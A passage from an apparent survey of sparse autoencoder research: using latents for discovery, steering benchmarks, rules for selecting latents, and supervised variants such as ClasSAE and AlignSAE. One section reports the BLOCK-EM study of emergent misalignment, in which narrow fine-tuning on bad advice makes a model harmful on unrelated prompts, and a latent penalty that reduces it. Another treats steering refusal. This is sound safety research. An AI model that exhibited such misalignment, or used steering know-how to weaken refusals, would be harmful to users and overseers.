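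They also argue that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. A latent that fires on only some headlines about surprise is a poor detector, but it may be enough to suggest that surprise predicts clicks. The researcher can then label headlines for surprise directly and test this.

Peng and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a method closely related to SAEs to examine how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. When the first line ended in "grab it", a unit for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and experiments that changed the model's activations supported this. Peng and colleagues also cite work that used latents to find that raters favoured toxic chatbot replies in some data.

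The comparison without the SAE supports their argument, since latents improved prediction only slightly but produced 50% more significant hypotheses than the best alternative. Latents also revealed flaws in several labelled datasets, which are further examples of discovery. However, a dense probe could have led to two of the three discoveries that Kantamneni and colleagues describe, so an SAE isn't always necessary.

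The argument about lost information also applies to discovery. If an SAE has no latent for a property, the property will not appear among the hypotheses. Checking the descriptions on new data removes false hypotheses but does not reveal missing ones. The drop in AUC on headlines suggests that such losses can be substantial.

HypotheSAEs' measured success also depends on the methods it was compared with. HypoGeniC used the smaller GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o to describe its latents. Language models have improved greatly since that comparison in early 2025, and asking one directly for hypotheses might now work much better. HypotheSAEs would still be cheaper on large datasets, because a language model does not have to process every training text. On the speeches it cost $1.29, compared with $11.02 for HypoGeniC and $69.92 for NLParam, even though those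 two used less than a fifth of the training data.

The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones also doesn't explain every result. Rakuten's detector of personal data had a known target, yet it worked better with latents than with raw activations. SHIFT involved both kinds of task, because a person first discovered which latents a classifier relied on and then removed the irrelevant ones. In the version published in 2026, Peng and colleagues softened their position and wrote that SAEs may also be useful for known concepts. They also acknowledge the possible objection that the most important problems involve known concepts. Someone who mainly wants to detect harmful requests gains little from a tool that is better at discovering unknown concepts.

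Smith and Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind study that reported negative results on harmful requests, later co-wrote *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which uses latents to find differences between language models' replies. One hypothesis was that Grok-4 offers further help at the end of a reply much more often than GPT-5. Others concerned Markdown tables and corrupted characters in GPT-OSS-120B's replies. Such surface properties can be legitimate answers here, as they can when detecting AI-written text.

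### Galaxy images

In *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, Wu and Walmsley (2025) compared latents with known categories and looked for new ones. They used images from the Euclid space telescope and labels from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers answer questions about a galaxy's shape. They studied two image networks, one trained to predict the volunteers' answers and the other trained without labels to fill in images with 90% of the area hidden.

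They trained a Matryoshka SAE on each network's embeddings and compared its latents with principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. For each latent or component, they found the Galaxy Zoo label with the strongest rank correlation, ignoring the sign. The table gives the average correlation for the five or 64 most frequently active latents and for the same number of leading components.

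| Network | Number compared | Principal components | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on volunteers' labels | 5 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Trained on volunteers' labels | 64 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Trained without labels | 5 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Trained without labels | 64 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

The first five principal components did best on the network trained with labels, as expected, because that training makes the labelled distinctions a major source of variation in the embeddings. Later components matched the labels much less well, while the latents' match declined more slowly. Someone who wanted only the main known categories would do better with a few principal components.

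The high scores on the other network are less impressive than they look because many of its latents and components responded to image defects, such as saturated stars. The labels they matched best were often the ones volunteers use to report such defects. Reconstructing whole images required the network to represent large defects, even though they carry no information about a galaxy's shape.

These correlations also can't measure how well the latents reveal new properties, since a latent for a property the volunteers weren't asked about could score close to zero. Wu and Walmsley therefore looked at the images that activated the latents most. They found some latents for properties outside the Galaxy Zoo scheme, including dust lanes in disk galaxies seen from the side and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Other latents were hard to interpret.

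## Steering a model toward a chosen concept

The target in steering is a property of the model's output, such as mentioning baseball whatever the question. A latent matches this target if adding its decoder direction makes the answers mention baseball while keeping them fluent and relevant. Even the obvious candidate, a latent that fires on text about baseball, may do little to make the model write about baseball. Much of the disagreement about steering with SAEs is about how to choose the latent.

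### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of steering. For each layer tested, it used 500 concepts taken from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept came with a latent that was supposed to represent it. Methods that learn from labels had 144 training examples per concept.

The steered model followed ordinary instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it was related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

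score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. A fluent, relevant answer without the concept therefore scores 0, and so does an answer made unreadable by repeating the concept's name. An answer that gets 1 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two ratings has a score of 1.5.

The table gives results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. DiffMean is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detecting and steering. LoReFT learns to edit the activations, and LoRA learns small changes to the model's weights. For prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept.

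| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, latent whose description supplied the concept | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent with the highest AUC | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting did best by far. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that comparing the SAE with prompting can seem unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions. But the SAE also did worse than every supervised method in the table, including DiffMean, which needs only two averages, though the gap to DiffMean was small at layer 31.

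For each concept, Wu and colleagues max-pooled the latents over each training example and chose the one with the highest AUC. The last row shows that these latents detected the concepts better than the latents whose descriptions had supplied the concepts, but steered no better.

### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that SAEs did badly on AxBench partly because of how the benchmark chose latents. It relied on descriptions based on the text that activates a latent, which may differ from the text the latent makes the model write. To separate the two, the paper gives each latent an input score and an output score.

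Both scores use a list of 20 tokens, which Arad and colleagues make with a method called the logit lens. They treat the latent's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation, and list the tokens the model would then predict most strongly.

The input score is based on up to 100 texts that strongly activate the latent. It is the share of these texts in which the token that activates the latent most is on the list. If that token is on the list in 37 of 45 texts, the score is 0.82.

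For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and increase the latent's value by ten times the largest latent value on that prompt. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

output score = P with the latent increased − P without the change

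A latent on layer 22 of Gemma 2 has forms of the word "hair" at the top of its list. Its input score is 0, so none of the tokens that activate it most are on the list. Its output score of 0.808 means that increasing the latent made one listed token by far the most likely next token. At a moderate strength, it made the model continue "She saw a" by describing a girl whose hair was a mess.

A layer 8 latent whose list includes forms of "primary" has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. At low and medium strengths, steering with it did not bring the concept into the text. At a high strength, the model repeated "school", as if predicting the word after "primary".

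Arad and colleagues calculated input and output scores for 100 random latents on each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In between, both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that commonly accompany the top token. For example, a latent whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses".

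The output score favours latents that promote one particular word. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the formula reduces the probability of even a token ranked 1,000th by less than 1%. The score is therefore almost equal to the increase in one token's probability. A latent for crime that gives 20 related words a probability of 4% each scores only about 0.04, although the words total 80%, while a latent that gives a single word a probability of 80% scores 0.8.

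### How much filtering gained

Arad and colleagues first measured success by counting how many listed tokens appeared in 20-token continuations. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average from about 0.5–0.6 per continuation to 1.1–1.4. Removing the same number of latents at random did not help. Some improvement was to be expected, because the output score and the success measure used the same list of tokens.

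AxBench is a more independent test because its judge rates the concept in the latent's description. Arad and colleagues used AxBench's pairs of concepts and latents, except those whose latents had low output scores.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

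The paper describes the gain from filtering as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. Its highest scores are about three times those in AxBench, but most of the difference at layer 31 was there before filtering. Filtering raised the paper's own scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they sampled different instructions or because ratings by a language model are unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging may be another reason. Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as computing a harmonic mean for each answer and then averaging these. Arad and colleagues describe averaging each rating over five answers before taking the harmonic mean, which never gives a lower score and often gives a higher one. For example, if all five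 answers are rated 2 for fluency and relevance, but only two are rated 2 for containing the concept and the other three are rated 0, AxBench's order gives 0.8 and the other order gives 1.33.

The comparison with supervised methods is uncertain, partly because the supervised scores cover all the concepts, while the filtered SAE scores leave out those whose latents failed the filter. At layer 31, the filtered SAE score of 0.470 is above ReFT-r1's 0.401 but below LoRA's 0.580. At layer 20, Arad and colleagues report reaching 90.7% of the best comparable method's score. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA's score of 0.602, but the SAE score is only 87% of ReFT-r1's 0.630.

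Filtering therefore identifies latents that are unlikely to work, but it doesn't find replacements. If the baseball latent has a low output score, a user who wants text about baseball has to look for another latent. Computing the output score requires no labels and took about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor, so scoring an SAE with 16,384 latents would take about 27 hours.

The score also doesn't use the user's target, because the list of tokens comes from the latent itself. A latent that promotes commas can score as high as one that promotes baseball words. A user could supply the list instead. One of the methods for steering reasoning does this with keywords for a strategy.

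### Change in token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, proposed a rule that needs no list of tokens. It measures how much a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token. For the k most likely tokens, they define

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

A lower C means a more confident prediction. The experiment used k = 1, a neutral prompt and a steering factor of 10, and measured the change in C when the latent was amplified. If the most likely token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, C falls from 1.61 to 0.11, a change of −1.50. If the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.02, C rises to 3.91, a change of +2.30. The rule gives priority to latents that produce large changes in either direction. It needs no labels and takes one model run per latent, plus one unsteered run.

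Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs of five types on three models, at six levels of L0. For each SAE, they used the automatic descriptions of 100 latents as concepts and ran AxBench's test. The table gives the average scores.

| Selection | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

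The paper reports that the new rule improves steering by 52.52% compared with the output score. In the table, the relative gains are smaller, at 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models. The reported figure seems to be the average difference between the two methods' percentage improvements over using all latents, which is the table's first row. For example, on Gemma-2-2B the new rule improved on using all latents by 147%, while the output score improved on it by 75%, a difference of about 71 percentage points. The average difference over the three models is about 52.6 percentage points.

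Even the smaller gains may be too high. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tested how well several sets of highly ranked latents steered the model, and kept the best set. Some sets contained only a few latents, so chance could have raised the best score considerably. They gave the output-score rule the same number of latents, but the new rule still had an advantage because that number was the one that worked best for it.

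The new rule selects latents that strongly affect the model's output, regardless of which tokens become more or less likely. A latent that makes the model certain of a comma would count as much as one that makes it certain of "baseball". Only their descriptions link the selected latents to concepts, but the AxBench scores show that a latent's effect often fits its description.

#### Interpretability and steering

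Wang and colleagues also asked whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. They measured interpretability with the description-based test from SAEBench and used Kendall's τ to compare the 90 SAEs' rankings on interpretability and steering. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Before selection, τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The relationship was strongest among SAEs with an L0 of about 50 and disappeared at high L0.

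After selection by token confidence, τ was −0.07, which is not distinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not predict usefulness among the latents that steer best. However, this τ compares interpretability with the percentage improvement from selection, while the earlier τ compares it with the steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so interpretability could still predict the final score.

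### Predicting how hard a latent is to steer

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from decoder directions alone how strongly a latent must be steered to increase refusal. For each latent, they tried eight steering strengths from 0.25 to 20 and looked for the smallest that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts.

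The first main predictor was the highest cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and any other latent's. The second was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and the 50 nearest ones. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.4, moving the activation by 5 along one also moves it by 2 along the other. A latent whose neighbours also promote refusal should therefore need less steering.

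Latents with higher neighbour density usually needed less strength to steer. The rank correlation between density and required strength was −0.546 on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, −0.29 and −0.51 on two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and about −0.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were also 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer latents. But the correlation was close to zero on a late layer of Gemma-2-2B, and on Qwen3-8B, density did not predict the required strength among latents that could reach the threshold.

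Calculating density doesn't require running the model, but density alone cannot identify refusal latents. Khan and colleagues first selected latents that fired more often on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, then removed those that barely changed the model's output. They used density only to rank the rest. Density can save some trial and error in setting the steering strength, although it predicted the order of the latents much better than the actual strengths.

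The selected latents may also not be specific to refusal. For example, a latent for weapons might raise refusals by making a request seem more dangerous. On Llama, all 300 candidates reached the threshold at some strength. Khan and colleagues did not steer with random latents for comparison or measure other changes in behaviour. Latents in crowded regions could have more side effects, because steering with them also moves the activation along many neighbouring directions.

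### Selecting with labelled examples

Jørgensen and Hansen looked for latents that matched topic tags, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent fired. They counted the latent as detecting a tag if this share exceeded a cutoff, which they chose separately for each pair of latent and tag.

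They ranked the pairs by a version of F1 that makes rare and common tags comparable:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c × FP + FN)

Here TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For a tag that applies to a share π of posts, c = (1 − π₀)π / [π₀(1 − π)]. π₀ is set to 0.001, which penalizes false positives heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, c is about 10. A latent with 80 true positives, 40 false positives and 20 false negatives then has an ordinary F1 of 0.73 but a calibrated F1 of 0.27.

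They then dropped tags with too few posts, removed latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. Tag matching depends on which posts a latent fires on, and the output score measures its effect on the output. Suppose latent A fires on baseball posts but barely affects the output, latent B fires on them and promotes baseball words, and latent C promotes commas. A and B pass tag matching, and B and C pass the output score filter, so only B passes both.

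On Gemma-2-9B, the selected latents steered almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that latents selected by matching tags, without the output score, were surprisingly good at producing the tagged topic. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where selecting latents by AUC did not help. The difference may be because AxBench used only 144 examples per concept to choose latents and penalised false positives less heavily.

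The comparison with LoRA is approximate because the concepts were different. AxBench's included vague, automatically generated descriptions, while Stack Exchange tags are mostly clear topics. Keeping only the 50 best pairs also determines which tags are steered toward. The results show that some named topics have good latents, but a user's own topic may not be among them.

#### Adding neighbouring latents

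A target may also be split across several latents. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, start from two contrasting sets of examples, such as toxic and non-toxic versions of the same sentences. Existing rules score each latent by how differently it activates on the two sets, for example by mean difference, then combine the top k latents into one steering direction.

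Liu and colleagues found that increasing k eventually stopped improving steering and sometimes made it worse. When they replaced the lower half of the top 100 latents with latents drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150, some of the new sets steered better. They also trained probes on the same examples. Most latents with decoder directions similar to a probe's ranked near the top, but a few ranked much lower.

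Their selection rule, published in August 2026, uses similarity between latents and does not need the probe:

1. Rank the latents with an existing rule and keep the top 2k as candidates.
2. Go down the ranking, adding each latent and its nearest neighbours among the candidates, until there are k latents.
3. Multiply each added neighbour's weight by its highest cosine similarity to a latent from the ranking.

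For example, with k = 100 and three neighbours per latent, about 25 latents would come from the top of the ranking and the other 75 would be their neighbours. Finding the neighbours adds little computation, since it only requires comparing decoder directions.

They tested the rule on three tasks: making answers follow the supplied text when it conflicts with the model's memory, making movie reviews positive, and reducing toxicity. Across four ranking rules and two models, success rates rose in all 24 comparisons, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for reducing toxicity with mean-difference latents on Llama-2-7B.

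On that toxicity task, latents chosen by the original mean-difference rule reached 80.8% even without neighbours, compared with 67.9% for the difference between average activations and 71.4% for a probe's direction. This comparison with dense directions may be the more important result. The difference between average activations still did best at making Gemma-2-2B follow the supplied text. Unlike the SAE methods in AxBench, the latent-based methods here combined many latents, so their success doesn't show that any one latent matches the target.

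The labels also did not ensure that every latent was relevant. For reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, the top five mean-difference latents included one for anger and one for vulgar sexual language, but also one for medical test results. A latent about relationships had a neighbour about programming errors, with a cosine similarity of 0.44. Adding neighbours can therefore introduce more irrelevant latents when the original choice was poor.

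The table summarises what each rule needs and how the user's target affects the choice.

| Rule | Labels | Computation | Role of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output score (Arad and colleagues) | None | One run per latent | None, because the latent supplies its own tokens |
| Token confidence (Wang and colleagues) | None | One run per latent, plus one unsteered run | None |
| Geometry (Khan and colleagues) | None for ranking, but task prompts to find candidates | Comparison of decoder directions | Determines the candidates |
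| Tag matching (Jørgensen and Hansen) | Tagged posts | Activations for all posts, plus output scores | Determines which latents match |
| Neighbours (Liu and colleagues) | Contrasting examples | Activations for all examples, plus comparison of decoder directions | Determines the initial ranking |

None of these rules measures a latent's effect on the chosen behaviour before selecting that latent. Attribution, the rule used to remove gender from the biography classifier, estimates this effect from gradients. Measuring it directly requires steering with each candidate latent and judging the resulting text.

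### Misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, make this direct measurement for emergent misalignment, a behaviour they want to prevent. It occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect financial advice, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. They mainly used the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE on layer 20.

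Their selection has three stages and uses 44 prompts that are unrelated to finance:

1. **Find latents that changed.** They compare each latent's average activation in the original model and in a copy that has become misaligned through fine-tuning. They keep the latents with the largest increases and decreases.
2. **Test cause and effect.** They steer the original model with each candidate to see whether it becomes misaligned, and steer the misaligned copy in the opposite direction to see whether it improves. A candidate has to do both.
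3. **Compare at equal quality.** They vary the steering strength and rank the remaining latents by their largest effect while at most about 10% of answers are incoherent.

A language model judges the answers, so the method needs no labels for individual tokens or texts. However, it needs a misaligned copy of the model and many generated answers, so the first stage has to reduce the number of candidates. A latent that affects misalignment but changes little during fine-tuning would never reach the causal test.

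Ustaomeroglu and Qu selected 20 latents and then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a latent that had increased in the misaligned copy, the penalty on each token is

max(0, value in the new model − value in the original model)²

If a latent that had increased has a value of 1.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the new one, the penalty is 0.25. If its value falls to 0.5, there is no penalty. For a latent that had decreased, the original and new values swap places in the calculation, so only a fall adds a penalty. The method therefore discourages only changes in the direction associated with misalignment.

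Without the penalty, 40% of answers on a separate set of test prompts were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no increase in incoherent answers. The strongest penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers after layer 20, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its original level.

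The latents found with financial advice also worked for other fine-tuning tasks. Averaged over six domains at one penalty strength, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the fine-tuning task fell by about 4%. That task was to give bad advice, so the model mostly kept the narrow behaviour it was trained on, while the penalty prevented most of the broader misalignment. The method balanced preventing misalignment and preserving task performance better than four alternatives, including steering and a penalty on changes to the model's output.

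The causal test required the selected latents to raise and lower the rate of misaligned answers. This is better evidence that they match the chosen behaviour than a large change in the next token. Penalising random latents, or latents selected only by how much they changed, reduced misaligned answers less than penalising the latents that passed the test, or not at all.

The 20 latents don't cover everything in the model that can produce misalignment. Misalignment gradually returned with more epochs of training, even with strong penalties. It also returned when the later layers were frozen, so it didn't require changes in those layers. The misalignment disappeared when the new model's layer-20 activations were replaced with the original model's as it wrote its answers, which shows that the relevant information was still present at that layer.

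Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated their selection on the model in which misalignment had returned, and found other latents on the same layer that could control it. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower during long training. So a latent can pass a direct causal test for a behaviour even when the model has other ways to produce that behaviour.

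## Putting the target into training

A selection rule can only choose among the latents an SAE has already learned. Someone with labels could instead use the labels while training the SAE. To judge how much this helps, it is useful to know what a good set of latents would look like for at least one task. We know this for the task of completing a sentence with the right name, because earlier research worked out which variables the model uses.

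### A supervised dictionary for name completion

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". It detects which name is repeated and copies the other one, using a known group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Three variables describe such a prompt: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

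Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used these variables to build a dictionary of directions without training an SAE. The direction for the answer "Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that answer, minus the average over all prompts. The directions for the other values are computed in the same way, and an activation is then approximated as

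a ≈ overall average + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, with three active latents whose values are always 1. Makelov and colleagues tested it by measuring how much higher the model scored the right name than the repeated one. That difference normally averages about 3.3.

- **Sufficiency:** They replaced the activations of a group of heads with the reconstructions. If the difference is still 3.0, the sufficiency score is 3.0/3.3 = 0.91.
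- **Necessity:** They kept only the overall average and the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The difference should then fall as far as it does when only the average is left.
- **Control:** They changed one variable by swapping its direction, for example by adding u(Mike) − u(Mary). The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as when it receives the real activation from a prompt with Mike in place of Mary.

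The supervised dictionary did well on all three, so it could serve as a yardstick for SAEs.

### How close SAEs came

An SAE may represent the same variables with different latents, so Makelov and colleagues did not require a latent for "Mary". For each edit, they removed one latent active on the original prompt and added one active on the prompt with the new name, choosing the pair that brought the edited activation closest to the real activation on the new prompt. In a stricter version, they chose the latents that detected the old and new names with the highest F1.

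This freedom could make a poor SAE look good. If an SAE had one latent for every combination of two names and an order, swapping that latent would make any edit succeed, but it would replace the whole activation. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each removed latent had supplied:

weight of latent i = fᵢ dᵢ · (x̂ − c) / ‖x̂ − c‖²

If three latents contribute vectors of length 2, 1 and 1 at right angles to each other, their weights are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. An edit should remove about as much weight as the corresponding supervised edit does.

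Ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on name-completion prompts passed the sufficiency and necessity tests but gave poor control. Makelov and colleagues then tried newer types of SAE and searched for the training settings that gave the best edits. TopK SAEs and gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, gave edits nearly as good as the supervised dictionary's. The TopK SAEs did this with three active latents, the same number as the dictionary. Results were worse when the latents had to be good detectors of the names. Results were also much worse for an SAE with random, frozen decoder directions, so this test separated trained from random directions more clearly than several of the standard benchmarks.

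ReLU SAEs trained on ordinary web text did worse on all three tests. The SAEs trained on name-completion prompts were also trained without labels, but their training data made the target important for reconstruction. The prompts were built from templates, so the names and their order vary constantly while much else stays the same, and an SAE that doesn't encode them reconstructs poorly. Fine-tuning on chat data probably helped detect harmful requests for a similar reason.

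The result is limited to a narrow task with known variables. Each edit also used the activation from the prompt with the desired change, which a user steering a model on new text would not have.

### ClasSAE

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) uses class labels to change which latents fire. Along with the SAE, it trains a table M with a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of latent and class. The entries in M have a fixed sum, so M can't link every latent to every class.

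For an input x on which k latents are active, the score for class c is the average table entry of those latents:

s_c = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ M_ic

Here pᵢ is close to 1 if latent i is among the k strongest and close to 0 otherwise. The strength of a latent affects the score only through its rank. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + γ × (a term that revives unused latents) + μ × [log Σ_c exp(s_c) − s_correct]

Suppose four latents fire on a picture of a cat, and the only classes are cat and dog. Three of the latents are linked to cat and one to dog, so the scores are 0.75 and 0.25 and the expression in square brackets is 0.47. If all four were linked to cat, the expression would be 0.31. Training can reduce it to 0.31 by changing the table, or by changing the encoder so that another cat latent fires in place of the dog latent.

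Changing only the table would be the same as labelling the latents after training. Stępień and colleagues prove that, for a fixed encoder and a simpler version of the label term, the best table only marks the pairs in which a class uses a latent most. The new part is that the label term also changes the encoder. Choosing the top k latents is a yes-or-no step with no useful gradient, so they calculate pᵢ with a smooth approximation of that step.

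They tested three variants, which all use the smooth approximation in the label term but enforce sparsity differently. The soft variant reconstructs with BatchTopK and also trains the reconstruction through the smooth approximation, the hard variant uses ordinary BatchTopK, and the third uses an L1 penalty. The data were embeddings that the image network CLIP produced from ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and each SAE had 16,384 latents. TPP in the results below is the Targeted Probe Perturbation score described for biographies, which is high if ablating latents for one class harms only that class's probe.

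| SAE | Variance explained | Classification accuracy | TPP, 20 latents | TPP, 600 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.428 | 0.432 |
| BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| ClasSAE, soft | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.082 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE, hard | 0.910 | 0.789 | 0.064 | 0.517 |
| ClasSAE, L1 | 0.864 | 0.799 | 0.011 | 0.474 |
| ClasSAE, soft, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.001 | 0.453 | 0.052 |

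To classify an image, Stępień and colleagues picked the class with the highest s_c. For the SAEs trained without labels, they computed a table after training from how often each latent fired on each class. BatchTopK's accuracy was only 0.002 because this scoring method failed. Its latents explain 97% of the variance, so the low accuracy doesn't mean they lack information about the class. The ReLU SAE is a fairer comparison. The best variant beat it by only four points, and the soft variant did not beat it.

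The TPP results show that ClasSAE does not give each class its own latent. The table links each class to about 655 latents on average (40 × 16,384 / 1,000), so ablating 20 of them hardly affects the class. ClasSAE did best when 600 were ablated. Chanin's audit found this test unreliable, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

Stępień and colleagues also suppressed latents in proportion to their link with a target class and measured how much accuracy a classifier lost on the other classes. It lost 0.2–2.3 percentage points with ClasSAE and 3.4–42 points with five of the six SAE types trained without labels. ClasSAE also had by far the highest score for forgetting the target class. That score subtracts the effect of the same edit with its strengths shuffled among the relevant latents. If both edits erased the class completely, the SAE would score zero, so the score measures how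 much the ranking of latents matters rather than how well the edit removed the class.

### One reserved latent per target

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves a latent for each target. The main experiment used GPT-2 fine-tuned on invented biographies of 1,000 people, with questions about six kinds of fact, such as birth date, university and employer. The target was the kind of fact a question asked for. The SAE had six reserved latents and 10,000 free ones.

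They first trained the SAE only to reconstruct activations, then added three terms to the loss:

- a classification loss that makes the right reserved latent the most active of the six
- a penalty on correlations between reserved and free latents
- a loss for predicting the answer from the reserved latents

On layer 6, the right latent was the most active for every test question phrased as in training, and for 91% of questions with new phrasing. In a larger test with 91 kinds of fact, accuracy fell from 98.7% on the training questions to 75.7% on new phrasings and people. The reserved latents therefore depended partly on wording.

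To test control, Yang and colleagues asked the model for one fact while adding the decoder direction for another. For example, they asked when someone was born and steered toward "university". The model gave the fact they had steered toward in 84.7% of cases. (The abstract gives 94.8%, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Without the penalty on correlations, the right latent was still the most active for 69% of newly phrased questions, but steering worked in only 4.6% of cases.

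Control was also much weaker on questions that required two steps, such as naming the classmate of someone's mentor. The right latent was the most active at both steps in every case, but at most 7.9% of edits worked, compared with under 3% for an SAE trained without labels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from their training objective and may not reflect how the model itself organises the information.

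*Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar design on real text with Llama 3 8B. Its Guided SAE reserves latents for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal data. For every target, the best latent was the reserved one, and these latents had an average accuracy of 86%. The best single latent in an ordinary SAE averaged 70%, and it took about 41 of the ordinary SAE's latents to match one reserved latent.

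But other latents also carried information about the targets. Removing the best latent lowered accuracy by about 15 points, so the next best was still about 71% accurate, slightly better than the best latent of the ordinary SAE. The labels added one good latent but left the other information about the targets spread across latents.

The labels can also come from the model under study. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, train a small classifier on part of the SAE's latents to reproduce a language model's decisions. With 20 latents per task, ablating a latent on inputs where it was active changed the model's decision more often than the same ablation in a plain TopK SAE, for six of seven models. Because the method is meant to explain the language model's decisions, a good explanation should include any spurious correlation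 the model relies on.

### Preserving what a linear probe can read

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, changes the reconstruction objective without using labels. The new objective penalises differences between the predictions of a probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions and those of a probe trained on the original activations.

Take a batch of n tokens, with their activations as the rows of a matrix X. A target is a list y with one number per token. Ridge regression predicts y with a linear function while penalising large weights, and its predictions are

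K_X y, where K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The strength of the penalty is λ. If X̂ contains the reconstructions, fitting a new regression to them gives the predictions K_X̂ y. The distortion for this target is

‖K_X y − K_X̂ y‖²

Training estimates the average distortion over random targets, divides it by the size of the original predictions, and adds it to the reconstruction error.

Two reconstructions can have the same error but different distortions. Suppose one token has the activation (3, 0), another has (0, 1), and nλ = 1. For a target that is 1 on the second token and 0 on the first, the prediction on the second token is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. If the SAE shrinks that token's activation to (0, 0.5), the squared error is 0.25, the prediction falls to 0.2 and the distortion is 0.09. Shrinking the first token's activation to (2.5, 0) also gives a squared error of 0.25. But for a target that is 1 on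 the first token and 0 on the second, the prediction on the first token only falls from 0.90 to 0.86, a distortion of 0.0014, which is about 60 times smaller than for the weaker activation.

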